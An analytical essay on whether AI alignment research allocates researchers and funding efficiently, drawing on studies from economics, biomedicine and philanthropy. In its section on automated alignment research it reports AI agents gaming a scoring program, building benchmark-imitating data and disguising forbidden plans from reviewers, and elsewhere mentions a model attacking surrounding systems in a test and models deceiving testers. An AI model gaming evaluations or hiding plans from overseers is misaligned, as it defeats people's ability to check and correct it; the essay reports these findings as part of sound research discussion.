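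In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured the cost of getting biomedical scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health sets aside some of its money for topics it chooses, and Myers studied how scientists responded to these offers. He found that it takes a lot of money to move a scientist even a small distance from earlier work. He also found that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

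Alignment researchers may be able to change direction more easily than biologists, who often have to replace equipment and staff, but they too leave behind knowledge, contacts and a reputation. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful work a year in a busy direction and could do 12 in an empty one after a year of retraining. Over five years, staying produces 50 units and moving produces 48, and moving comes out ahead only after more than six years. A sensible researcher who expects the field to look completely different in five years will therefore stay in the busy direction, even though they could eventually do 20% more useful work a year in the empty one.

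The loss from moving leaves small differences between directions uncorrected but not large ones, as fees do on a prediction market. If the empty direction offered 20 units a year instead of 12, the researcher would make up that loss after two years.

Newcomers have no earlier direction to give up, so in principle they could fill the gaps most easily. Research fellowships expect to turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. But junior researchers need supervision from experienced ones, who are already scarce, and a direction nobody works on has no supervisors. Most newcomers will probably learn the directions their mentors know, and by the time they can work alone they will have something to lose by leaving. An empty direction resembles Kitcher's methods that need a critical mass, except that even its first few recruits are hard to train.

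### What do AI agents change?

AI agents could make it much cheaper to try a new direction. A researcher with an idea but no programming team could have agents write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

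Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since. The original authors may also have judged other approaches to their own questions harshly. The study is most useful for separating engineering from judgment, which research usually requires together. In July 2026, the agents could already do the engineering, but a person still had to judge whether the result was any good.

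In Yudkowsky's model, a project's appeal depends on both the time needed for engineering and the time needed to check agents' work. Suppose a project takes 60 days of engineering and 40 days of thought, and would earn 80 citations. That is 0.8 citations per workday, which is too low to guarantee that anyone will take it. If agents do the engineering, the researcher spends only 40 days, the rate rises to two per workday, and somebody will take the project. But if the researcher then needs another 60 days to find out what the agents got wrong, the rate falls back to 0.8 and the project is no more attractive than before.

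Agents also speed up work on popular directions. If they sped up every project equally, researchers would get more done but have no new reason to switch directions. However, a project that consists of 100 days of hard thought would gain nothing from agents, while the engineering projects it competes with now take less than half the time. Researchers are therefore likely to move towards directions with a lot of engineering and results that are easy to check. Some of those are neglected, but conceptual work on systems that don't yet exist could become more neglected.

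Agents might help more with retraining. A theorist who has never trained a model can now have an agent build an experiment, without spending a year learning how. In the earlier example, if retraining took three months instead of a year, moving to the empty direction would make up for the time spent retraining after a year and a half instead of six years. The theorist would still need enough experience, or a colleague with enough, to notice a bad result.

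Grantmaking may get harder, because AI agents make proposals easier to write while funders still have too few people to read them. In its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, Coefficient already filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated.

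## How soon does an alignment direction show whether it was right?

Somebody has to find out if a new direction worked, whether a person or an AI agent tried it. Suppose a researcher proposes a way to keep AI systems honest once they are far more capable than people. Nobody can test it on such systems until they exist, so the answer comes late. In the meantime the researcher can test the method on today's models, but that is a proxy for what people want to measure. Two colleagues who see the same test result may disagree about whether it measures the right kind of honesty.

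Patience helps with the delay and a better test helps with the proxy, but neither will end an argument about what the goal is.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to prove

Cancer drugs offer a good test of the effects of delay, because some take much longer to prove than others. The most direct way to test a cancer drug is to see whether patients who take it live longer. The difference shows up fairly soon in late-stage cancer, but may take many years to appear in early-stage cancer or when the drug is meant to prevent cancer.

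Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, used this variation to test whether private companies neglect slow projects. They collected new data on cancer research and compared groups of patients for whom a drug would take more or less time to reach the market. Trials take longer when patients live longer, so they used survival rates as a proxy for the wait. Companies invested less in drugs for the groups with longer waits.

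Their model gives two reasons why a company might do this even when the slow drug is worth more to society. One is the fixed length of a patent, which is typically 20 years from the application. Companies usually apply before their trials begin. If everything except the trial takes five years, a three-year trial leaves twelve years of protected sales, while a twelve-year trial leaves three.

The other reason is short-termism, meaning that a company gives the future less weight than society does. If society discounts future benefits at 3% a year, a dollar of benefit in 15 years is worth 64 cents today. A company that discounts at 10% values the same dollar at 24 cents.

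Some preference for quick projects is sensible. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, drugs for late-stage cancers cost less to develop, partly because their trials finish sooner, and society benefits from that saving too. Late-stage cancers might also have offered better scientific leads. A count of trials couldn't rule this out, so Budish and colleagues used several kinds of evidence, which together convinced them that private investment is distorted away from long projects. They judged the value of the years of life at stake to be large.

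One remedy they analysed is a surrogate endpoint, an early measure other than death that regulators accept as evidence that a drug works, such as whether a tumour has stopped growing. With one, a company might finish a trial in two years instead of twelve. They also considered research subsidies and changes to patents.

A surrogate can mislead, since a drug might shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Medical researchers can check for this in past trials that recorded both tumour size and survival. Alignment researchers use surrogates all the time, because every test on a current model stands in for the behaviour of a later one. But no one has yet observed both the early test and the final outcome for AI systems far more capable than people. Alignment researchers can at least check whether tests on one generation of models predict how the next behaves, and new generations arrive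 every few months. That would give some warning of failures that grow gradually, but hardly any of a failure that first appears when a model becomes able to deceive its testers.

### Funders who want to look right later

Funders could make up for companies' impatience by paying for slow projects, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has given a reason to doubt that they will. In *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* (2013), he argued that the largest gap between philanthropists' incentives and the public good comes from their wish to make decisions that look good in retrospect. He thought this could well leave many of the most important projects unfunded.

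Suppose one project has a 90% chance of producing 10 units of good, and another has a 5% chance of producing 1,000. The second is worth 50 units on average, more than five times as much as the first, but it will look like a mistake 95% of the time. A grantmaker who backs ten projects like the second has a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

A large funder can reduce this problem by backing many long shots. With a hundred of them, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. But the funder can point to that success only once other people recognise it, which might take decades for many alignment projects. Until then, the grantmaker has to defend a list of projects with no recognised results, much like Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs when clients withdraw their money before the price recovers.

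Researchers who depend on short grants face a similar pressure. A commenter in a discussion of the field said they had stopped grinding out papers, and would have stopped sooner if grants had not required visible progress. Another, who runs a training programme, wanted to give some newcomers a year or two to explore without a six-month grant deadline.

### Searching under the streetlight

That discussion followed *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post by John Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher who favours theoretical work. He thinks most of his colleagues work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not those problems matter. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

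Wentworth illustrates this with two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't reliably check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge the answer more easily. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob has some small, tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any problem likely to be a bottleneck. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure how they affect humanity's survival.

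This can reshape a field even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 10% of the people on the hard problem and 90% of those on the easy one have something to show for their work. Of the people with something to show, 80% stay for another year, compared with 20% of those without. After two years, about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 27 on the easy one. These numbers would be the same even if the hard problem were a hundred times more important.

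Wentworth doesn't think selection is the whole explanation. He imagines a third newcomer, Carol, who realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst cases nobody would notice that anything was wrong, so researchers couldn't learn from their mistakes. Carol briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can solve the harder problem. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking and that they would probably call his account unfair.

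His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years after their PhD. He says such people tend to see how to start on the hard problems when others don't, and he would like them to form a mostly separate community.

### Was Bob wasting his time?

Wentworth's example depends on his verdict that debate leads nowhere important. One commenter called this verdict massively overconfident. The commenter wrote that theory can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but that nobody has done this for debate or for eliciting latent knowledge, and that researchers may be giving up at the first apparent obstacle. If that is right, Alice may have left too early, and Bob's small results may be typical of the early stages of a good direction.

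Other people replied that indirect progress can be real. One compared alignment with language research, where critics long said that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that making them bigger was not progress towards understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the paper showing that performance improves predictably with scale went almost unnoticed at first. The commenter thought interpretability might be in a similar position now, but might still turn out to be a dead end.

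Someone who replied in defence of the post accepted that progress on a hard problem needn't look like a direct attack on it. They proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be useful after the rest of the problem had been solved and other things had changed. The question is sensible, but answering it requires guessing what the rest of the solution will look like. According to a later reply in the same exchange, interpretability was an exception, and with about ten times as much time the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

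Theorists can also go astray for years without evidence that they are wrong. One commenter called the theoretical work that Wentworth favours a castle in the clouds, and thought the field's worst mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real models. Early theorists sometimes assumed an AI system with unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between the system and the world. A defender answered that machine-learning researchers make both assumptions all the time, and that studying a limiting case is ordinary mathematics. Another commenter guessed that sticking with a failing theory had done about as much harm as choosing problems because they are easy to work on, citing leading research programmes from 2018 that had since made little progress.

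So feedback can show someone like Bob that an experiment failed, but it also makes him more prone to a different error, because he may never ask whether the experiment mattered. The theorist asks that question constantly but may take ten years to discover a mistake in the first step.

A later review, published under *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising work by tractability, or how much progress a given effort is likely to bring. It also cites Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway.

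The drunk may be right to look under the lamp, even if he probably dropped his keys in the park. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they are in the park and a 20% chance that they are under the lamp. If they are under the lamp, a search there has a 90% chance of finding them, but a search in the dark park has only a 5% chance even if they are there. Looking under the lamp succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and looking in the park with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, so he should start under the lamp.

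Suppose Bob searches under the lamp and finds nothing. The chance that the keys are there falls to about 2.4%, so a second search there would succeed about 2.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a search in the park. A friend who arrives then should search the park. Tractability is a good reason for the first few people to work where results come easily, but a much weaker one for the hundredth, unless each newcomer covers something the others missed. Wentworth's criticism is therefore stronger when applied to how a field divides its people than when applied to Bob.

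### When nobody agrees on what was lost

The writer Brian Tomasik thinks efficiency is inherently less plausible in charity than in finance because donors have no common unit of good, and one person's good may be another's harm. His examples include abortion and gun control. Traders who disagree about everything else can still agree on who made more money, but two donors on opposite sides of the abortion debate could agree on every fact about a campaign's effects and still disagree about whether it succeeded.

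A common unit alone wouldn't make charity efficient. Donors can already buy far more years of healthy life by giving to malaria prevention than to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children, and many still choose the wish charity. But without a unit, nobody can show donors that they are making a mistake.

Alignment researchers have a version of this problem, although most of them would say they want the same thing. Nate Soares has surveyed current research proposals and argues that they neglect a "hard bit" of alignment. He expects AI systems to become generally capable quite suddenly at some point. He thinks that their alignment won't carry over nearly as well, and that many of the good properties developers had observed will break. Someone who believes this will learn little from the good behaviour of a system that hasn't yet made the jump.

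Other researchers give current behaviour more weight. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, although the main problem is still open, as the title says. A critic replied that today's models do provide evidence about the difficult parts, because they show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

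The disagreement can persist however many tests are run. Suppose two researchers each think that a method has a 50% chance of working on very capable systems, and the method then passes a test on current ones. The first researcher thinks a pass is nine times as likely if the method will work later than if it won't, so their estimate rises to 90%. The second thinks a pass is equally likely either way, so they stay at 50% and would still be there after ten more tests of the same kind. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the systems around it in a test where its predecessor often did. The first researcher would count this as real progress, while the second could accept the figures and learn almost nothing about the problem they care about.

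When a field has no agreed test, people may back whatever answer is popular. The economist Robin Hanson calls this a "consensus game", as opposed to an "outcome game", in which people want to be seen backing decisions that later prove right. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that slow feedback pushes AI safety researchers towards the consensus game, and thought that nobody had any concrete feedback yet about what would align systems as intelligent as people. Somebody else objected that people can tell which ideas make sense by thinking hard about them. That may be true of an individual, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two people who have both thought hard and disagree.

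When a prominent group gives up on a direction, people can also take that as proof that the direction was wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered a theoretical approach to alignment called agent foundations. According to one commenter, who considers the approach essential, many people concluded that all such work was doomed when MIRI essentially declared defeat. The commenter blamed MIRI itself for several of its difficulties, including poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research. One institute's failure is weak evidence about a whole direction, just as one trader's loss on a share is weak evidence of what the share is worth.

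Another commenter proposed forecasting how much MIRI would like a piece of research if asked in five years. People could at least settle this forecast, since it would have a date and a judge. But it would only be useful to people who trust MIRI's judgement, and those who disagree with MIRI about what the problem is most need a way to settle the matter.

### Ten failures with a score

Some alignment problems do have a quick and widely accepted score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten of them at Anthropic. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination, reward hacking and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

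For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to see. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

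The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved. If a model started at 0.4 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 and training raised it to 0.7, the method had closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

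These were still proxies, so Chen and colleagues checked the methods in other ways. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every failure they improved behaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke that failure. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. A single easy measure was therefore a poor guide to whether a method worked, much worse than several different measures together.

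For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison.

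The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

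Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a higher score. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

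### Does cheap search help the directions without a score?

If agents can do the scorable work, people could work on the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. Building a benchmark would become more valuable, because thousands of dollars' worth of searching could then replace years of human effort. Failures that people neglected only because nobody had measured them would get more attention.

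Researchers who want credit may not move to problems without benchmarks, however. Suppose a researcher can earn 10 units of credit a year by improving benchmark scores, or 6 by working on a problem that has no benchmark. Agents then let the researcher produce ten times as many improvements. Staying still earns more credit unless colleagues cut the credit for each improvement to less than 6% of what it was. A researcher who cares only about impact has more reason to leave, because the agents seem to need little help in choosing methods.

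The agents also concentrate on familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and on power-seeking 95% did. In both cases, that technique already dominated the literature. Running more agents of this kind won't do much to produce unusual methods. Chen and colleagues found a cheap way to get more novel proposals, by having another model reject any that weren't novel enough. In the longer conversations, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. It is hard to conclude much from two trials, but a funder could afford to try this on many problems.

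All of this requires a score. Chen and colleagues write that for failures with no benchmark, agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". They count eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight, which includes debate, among the tasks that are hard to supervise. By that standard, Alice and Bob both lack a score to guide their work. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, because some failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days.

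People could still hand the unscored work to agents and judge the results themselves, but Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this can fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. The research might look convincing but contain a critical mistake that neither the people nor the agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. If the agents had openly failed to find a solution, developers would at least know that the problem was unsolved.

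This could make neglect worse in a way that outsiders can't easily see. A funder can now notice that almost nobody is working on a hard conceptual problem. If agents produced hundreds of plausible papers on it, the direction would look busy, and a researcher who might have found the mistake would have less reason to work on it. Search by agents will probably reduce neglect of problems that people can learn to score within a few years, but where nobody can agree on a score, it is more likely to draw people away or hide the neglect.

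## How efficient are research fields when someone measures them?

Economists and biologists have tried to measure how well other sciences divide their people and money. Several found large losses, but each estimate depends on an assumption about what the scientists they studied could have achieved by doing something else.

### The joint hypothesis problem

Economists who test whether a financial market is efficient need an assumption of this kind too. Suppose that shares in small companies return 12% a year on average, while a standard model of risk puts the fair return, E(r | Φ) in Fama's notation, at 8%. The average excess return is then 4%. Investors may have overlooked a bargain, or small companies may carry a risk that the model leaves out, making 12% the fair return.

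Any test of efficiency therefore also tests a model of fair returns, and a bad result doesn't show whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Another fifty years of 12% returns would make us more certain that the gap exists, but wouldn't explain it. Palm and 3Com were a useful case because anyone could see the mistake by comparing two prices for the same shares, without a model of risk.

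In research the problem is worse, because nobody can observe r either. Suppose 100 people work on direction A and 10 on direction B. One more person adds b/n to a direction, where n is the number of people already there and b is how promising the direction is. If A is ten times as promising as B, one more person adds the same in both, and the field is efficient. If the two are equally promising, one more person adds ten times as much in B. The headcounts are the same in both cases, so someone has to estimate b to tell whether the field has divided its people well.

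### What professors would pay for research money

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses what scientists said they would pay for more research money and more free time to estimate how productive they believe they are. This method does not require counting papers or putting a price on discoveries.

Suppose a workshop owner sells stools at $20 each and would pay at most $60 for an extra hour of labour. She must expect that hour to produce three more stools. This inference fails if she can hire unlimited labour at $30 an hour, because she would then never offer more than $30, however productive the labour was. The method works only if each extra unit of the input is harder to obtain than the last. Research money meets this condition, since professors who want more have to spend more time raising it.

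In the survey, 4,003 American professors in fields from the humanities to medicine considered four hypothetical five-year offers from their university. Two offers came with a lower salary but extra guaranteed research money, $250,000 in one and $1 million in the other. The third removed all administrative duties for a lower salary, and the fourth added 20 hours of duties a month for a higher salary. The professors gave the lowest salary at which they would accept each offer.

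The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research money, so $250,000 over five years is worth about $5,000 a year in salary. One less hour of administration is worth $68.

A professor who offers a lot for research money might be very productive, or might just care less about salary. To separate the two, Bertolotti and colleagues built a model of people who value their salary, their research output and their free time. A professor's output is

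Y = αB^γ R^(1−γ)

where B is the research budget and R is research time. The exponent γ measures how much the work depends on money, and α is the professor's productivity. With γ = 0.5, for example, four times the budget doubles output if research time stays the same. Doubling both the budget and the time always doubles output.

Even after adjustments for field, rank and many other characteristics, the professors' estimates of their own productivity, α, were about 30 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. Professors with higher estimates had also published more, which suggests that the estimates partly reflect real differences in productivity.

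Bertolotti and colleagues then calculated how a planner who knew every professor's α would allocate guaranteed money and administrative duties. The planner couldn't move money between five broad fields, and professors could respond by changing how they spent their time. The correlations between professors' actual budgets and research hours and the planner's ideal ones were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. They would be near zero if universities and funders allocated resources at random, so the present system favours productive people. But on average, research time differed from the ideal by about 10 hours a week, and budgets by about $70,000 a year. Each gap is roughly half the average level.

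The planner's allocation raised total output by about 160%. Almost all of the gain came from moving money; moving only the administrative duties raised output by about 1%. Budgets were about as unequal as before, so the planner didn't simply concentrate money on a few star researchers.

Welfare rose far less than output. The professors were only 3% to 5% better off. If professors capture a tenth of the value of their work, as Bertolotti and colleagues assume, the total benefit to society rose by 5% to 16%.

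### How can 160% more output equal 40% more money?

Bertolotti and colleagues also calculated that achieving the same gain without better allocation would require about 40% more total research funding, or some $14 billion a year for all the professors their sample represents. This looks impossible at first, because if doubling both money and time only doubles output, 40% more money for everyone should raise output by 40% at most.

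In the calculation, the extra money raises each professor's guaranteed funding by the same percentage, rather than raising everyone's budget by 40%. Guaranteed funding has to roughly triple, so a professor who relies on it gets about three times the budget, while one who has to raise every dollar gets nothing extra.

Suppose Ann has $40,000 of guaranteed funding and produces 80 units of research, Ben raises $160,000 from new grants and produces 20, and each one's output is proportional to their budget. Tripling guaranteed funding raises Ann's budget to $120,000 and her output to 240 units, and changes nothing for Ben. Total funding rises 40%, from $200,000 to $280,000, while total output rises 160%, from 100 units to 260.

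Real professors differ less neatly than Ann and Ben, and part of the estimated gain comes from changes in their behaviour. Professors with more guaranteed money spend less time applying for grants, and their total research time rises by about 25%. They also raise less money themselves, so total funding grows less. If they didn't change how they spent their time, total funding would have to rise by 85% to achieve the same gain.

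The 40% figure is therefore easy to misread. If a government gave every professor a 40% larger budget, the gain would probably be much smaller than 160%.

### What the estimate leaves out

Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as plausible upper bounds. The choices were hypothetical, so a professor lost nothing by answering carelessly. The answers also reflect professors' beliefs about their own productivity, which may be wrong. Only about 3% of the people invited completed the survey, but their publication and grant records looked much like everyone else's. The survey also asked what professors would pay to gain research money, but the planner would have to take money away from some of them.

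To check for careless answers, the survey included a question about how much the professors would pay for fast home internet, which should be unrelated to their research productivity. Professors who offered more for internet tended to offer different amounts for research money and time, but the effect was small.

The joint hypothesis problem reappears when Bertolotti and colleagues look for causes. Women had about $10,000 a year less research funding than is optimal in the model, and spent about an hour a week less on research. Women may be getting too few resources, or the model may be wrong about their preferences or productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but acknowledge they can't distinguish between them.

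Rank, age, gender and other visible characteristics explained very little of which professors had too large or too small a budget. Even if the potential gain from reallocating budgets is real, someone reading the professors' CVs could hardly say whose to raise. A field can waste a great deal and still be efficient relative to an ordinary outsider, because the outsider can't name a change that would predictably help.

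The model's most important limit for judging research directions is that its planner reallocates resources among professors but doesn't move them to other topics. Each professor has a fixed productivity, and the model assigns the same public benefit to a professor's output regardless of topic. If everyone in a field worked on a worthless direction, but the most productive people had the most money, the calculation would show little room for improvement. A study of directions would also need to include the cost of changing direction, which Myers had already found to be high among biomedical scientists.

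### Staying close to famous molecules

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years to study how scientists choose experiments. They modelled knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. Biomedical scientists mostly explored around central, important molecules. Rzhetsky and colleagues thought this cautious strategy probably helped the scientists' careers, but they calculated that it slowed discovery, especially in mature fields, and that taking more risks and repeating fewer experiments would have uncovered the network faster.

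Caution might slow discovery more as a field matures. If ten laboratories each test one of a hundred possible links around a famous molecule, few will choose the same one. Once only five links remain, at least five of the ten experiments must duplicate another. Some duplication is useful as a check, but a laboratory that moved to a less familiar molecule would then be more likely to find something new.

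This result also depends on a model of value. The speed at which scientists uncover the network is a good measure of efficiency only if the links they neglect are about as useful as the ones they study. Some molecules are famous because they matter in many diseases, so some of the apparent timidity may be good judgement.

*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) traced three decades of discoveries about how proteins and genes interact in baker's yeast, and found signs of both efficiency and inefficiency. Scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, as they would in an efficient field. But they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, and the paper concluded that this had slowed innovation.

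*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examines how scientists combine known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists published discoveries from only a small share of the possible combinations, and accumulated discoveries faster when the original facts were close together in the citation network. The study attributes this pattern to path dependence, meaning that earlier discoveries steer later ones. It also acknowledges that scientists may have tried many of the unpublished combinations and got negative results.

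### What happens after a star dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. If outsiders had been neglecting good opportunities in an eminent scientist's field, they might take them up after that scientist died.

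To define a star's field, Azoulay and colleagues took each paper on which the star was the last author, usually as head of the laboratory, in the five years before death. For each paper, an algorithm found articles on similar subjects by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords, without using citations or collaborations. Each set of articles formed a subfield, which contained about 76 articles on average by the time the star died.

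This produced 3,076 subfields in which a star scientist had died. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The two groups had grown at similar rates until the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later difference.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the others' gain outweighed their decline. Azoulay and colleagues estimated a total increase of about 5%, too imprecise to distinguish confidently from zero.

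The extra papers were unusually good, at least as measured by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% of all biomedical articles for their year rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions, but were more likely to draw on research from outside it and less likely to build on the star's own work. Their papers did not generally overturn what the field believed, so this differs from Planck's account, in which a rejected theory eventually wins.

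Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Entry rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, compared with 4% for the others. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held most of the subfield's funding. These comparisons show correlations, and several are too imprecise to establish a difference.

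An everyday version of the banknote inference would have gone wrong in these subfields. An outsider who saw few other outsiders there could have concluded that outsiders had nothing useful to contribute, when the star's presence was discouraging them from entering. The condition of informed, independent actors fails if people who can judge a research direction stay away because of who already works in it.

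It is harder to say how much this harmed science. The newcomers must have given up other work, and Azoulay and colleagues did not measure the loss to the newcomers' old fields. The abstract of an earlier version concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the published abstract does not include this claim. Establishing it would require comparing the newcomers' gains with the work they gave up and the loss of the star's own work. Citations are also a poor guide to value in a field where colleagues share blind spots.

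The subfields in this study are smaller than research directions, and none was empty. The evidence is strongest for busy areas that one person or group dominates, and much weaker for directions nobody has tried.

### Looking for causes that nobody funds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, expected to find many neglected opportunities in charity. He thought donors chased good stories, so many causes with a strong analytical case but a dull story would be underfunded. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) explains why several years of searching changed his mind.

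One of his best guesses for an ignored cause had been research on how to improve research. In 2012 GiveWell couldn't identify any major foundation working on it. When its staff looked more closely, they found several, along with funders who paid for such projects but classified them under a particular science.

People were already spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids, though unlikely catastrophes had seemed another good place to look. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had run a programme on biological threats for several years, and closed it after American government spending on biodefence grew from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget. Sloan credited its programme with drawing attention to the problem, but GiveWell was not convinced.

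Karnofsky concluded that it was nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone had ignored. Since one or two unusual funders can fill a gap, he no longer thought people could identify neglected causes just by asking which ones sounded too technical or too strange; they had to find out who was working on them.

Karnofsky said he still believed that a great deal of money went to causes far worse than the best ones, and that hardly anyone compared causes systematically before choosing. GiveWell had found it hard to discover good opportunities that the best foundations had missed, but most donors could still be doing badly. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, misread the post as proof that charity is an efficient market.

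A reader of the post suggested that charity's problem might be that weak projects get too much money, rather than that strong ones get too little. This would fit a market without short-selling, because a donor who notices an underfunded charity can give to it, but nobody can profit by betting against an overfunded one.

Brian Tomasik objected that the important question is whether the people in a cause have enough money, since their mere presence isn't surprising. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had found *major* funders in every promising cause it examined. Nobody seemed to have reviewed all the causes systematically, so something else must have been drawing people towards neglected ones. Foundation staff often told GiveWell that they looked for neglected areas.

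His argument has some force, but GiveWell's list of causes wasn't a random sample. Its staff could investigate only causes that they had thought of or that someone had recommended, and a recommended cause is more likely to have a funder already. GiveWell's experience is therefore good evidence that well-known "neglected" causes usually have some support, but weaker evidence that no good cause goes unnoticed.

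### Would a survey settle it for alignment?

People have counted the researchers and funders in alignment, and they can ask experts which research directions matter most, but nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of what one more researcher achieves in each direction.

Comparing experts' ratings with headcounts would be a useful start, but it could easily mislead, because a field can put most of its people into its highest-rated direction and still have far too many there. Suppose experts agree that direction A is twice as promising as direction B, and that 100 people work on A and 10 on B. If one more person adds b/n, where b is the direction's promise and n is the number of people already working on it, the next researcher would add 2/100 in A and 1/10 in B. They would do five times as much good in B, even though experts rate it lower.

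The choice of experts also matters. Researchers usually work on a direction because they think highly of it, so A will probably rank highest if most of the people surveyed work on it. A survey could reduce this bias by reporting how people rate directions other than their own, but then fewer of the answers would come from specialists.

Borrowing from Bertolotti and colleagues and asking about trade-offs would be more informative. A survey could ask alignment researchers how much of their own salary they would give up for another equally able person to join each direction. For respondents who mainly want the problem solved, the answers would show where they expect an extra person to help most. These answers would still be beliefs, and people who disagree about which problems are hard would answer very differently.

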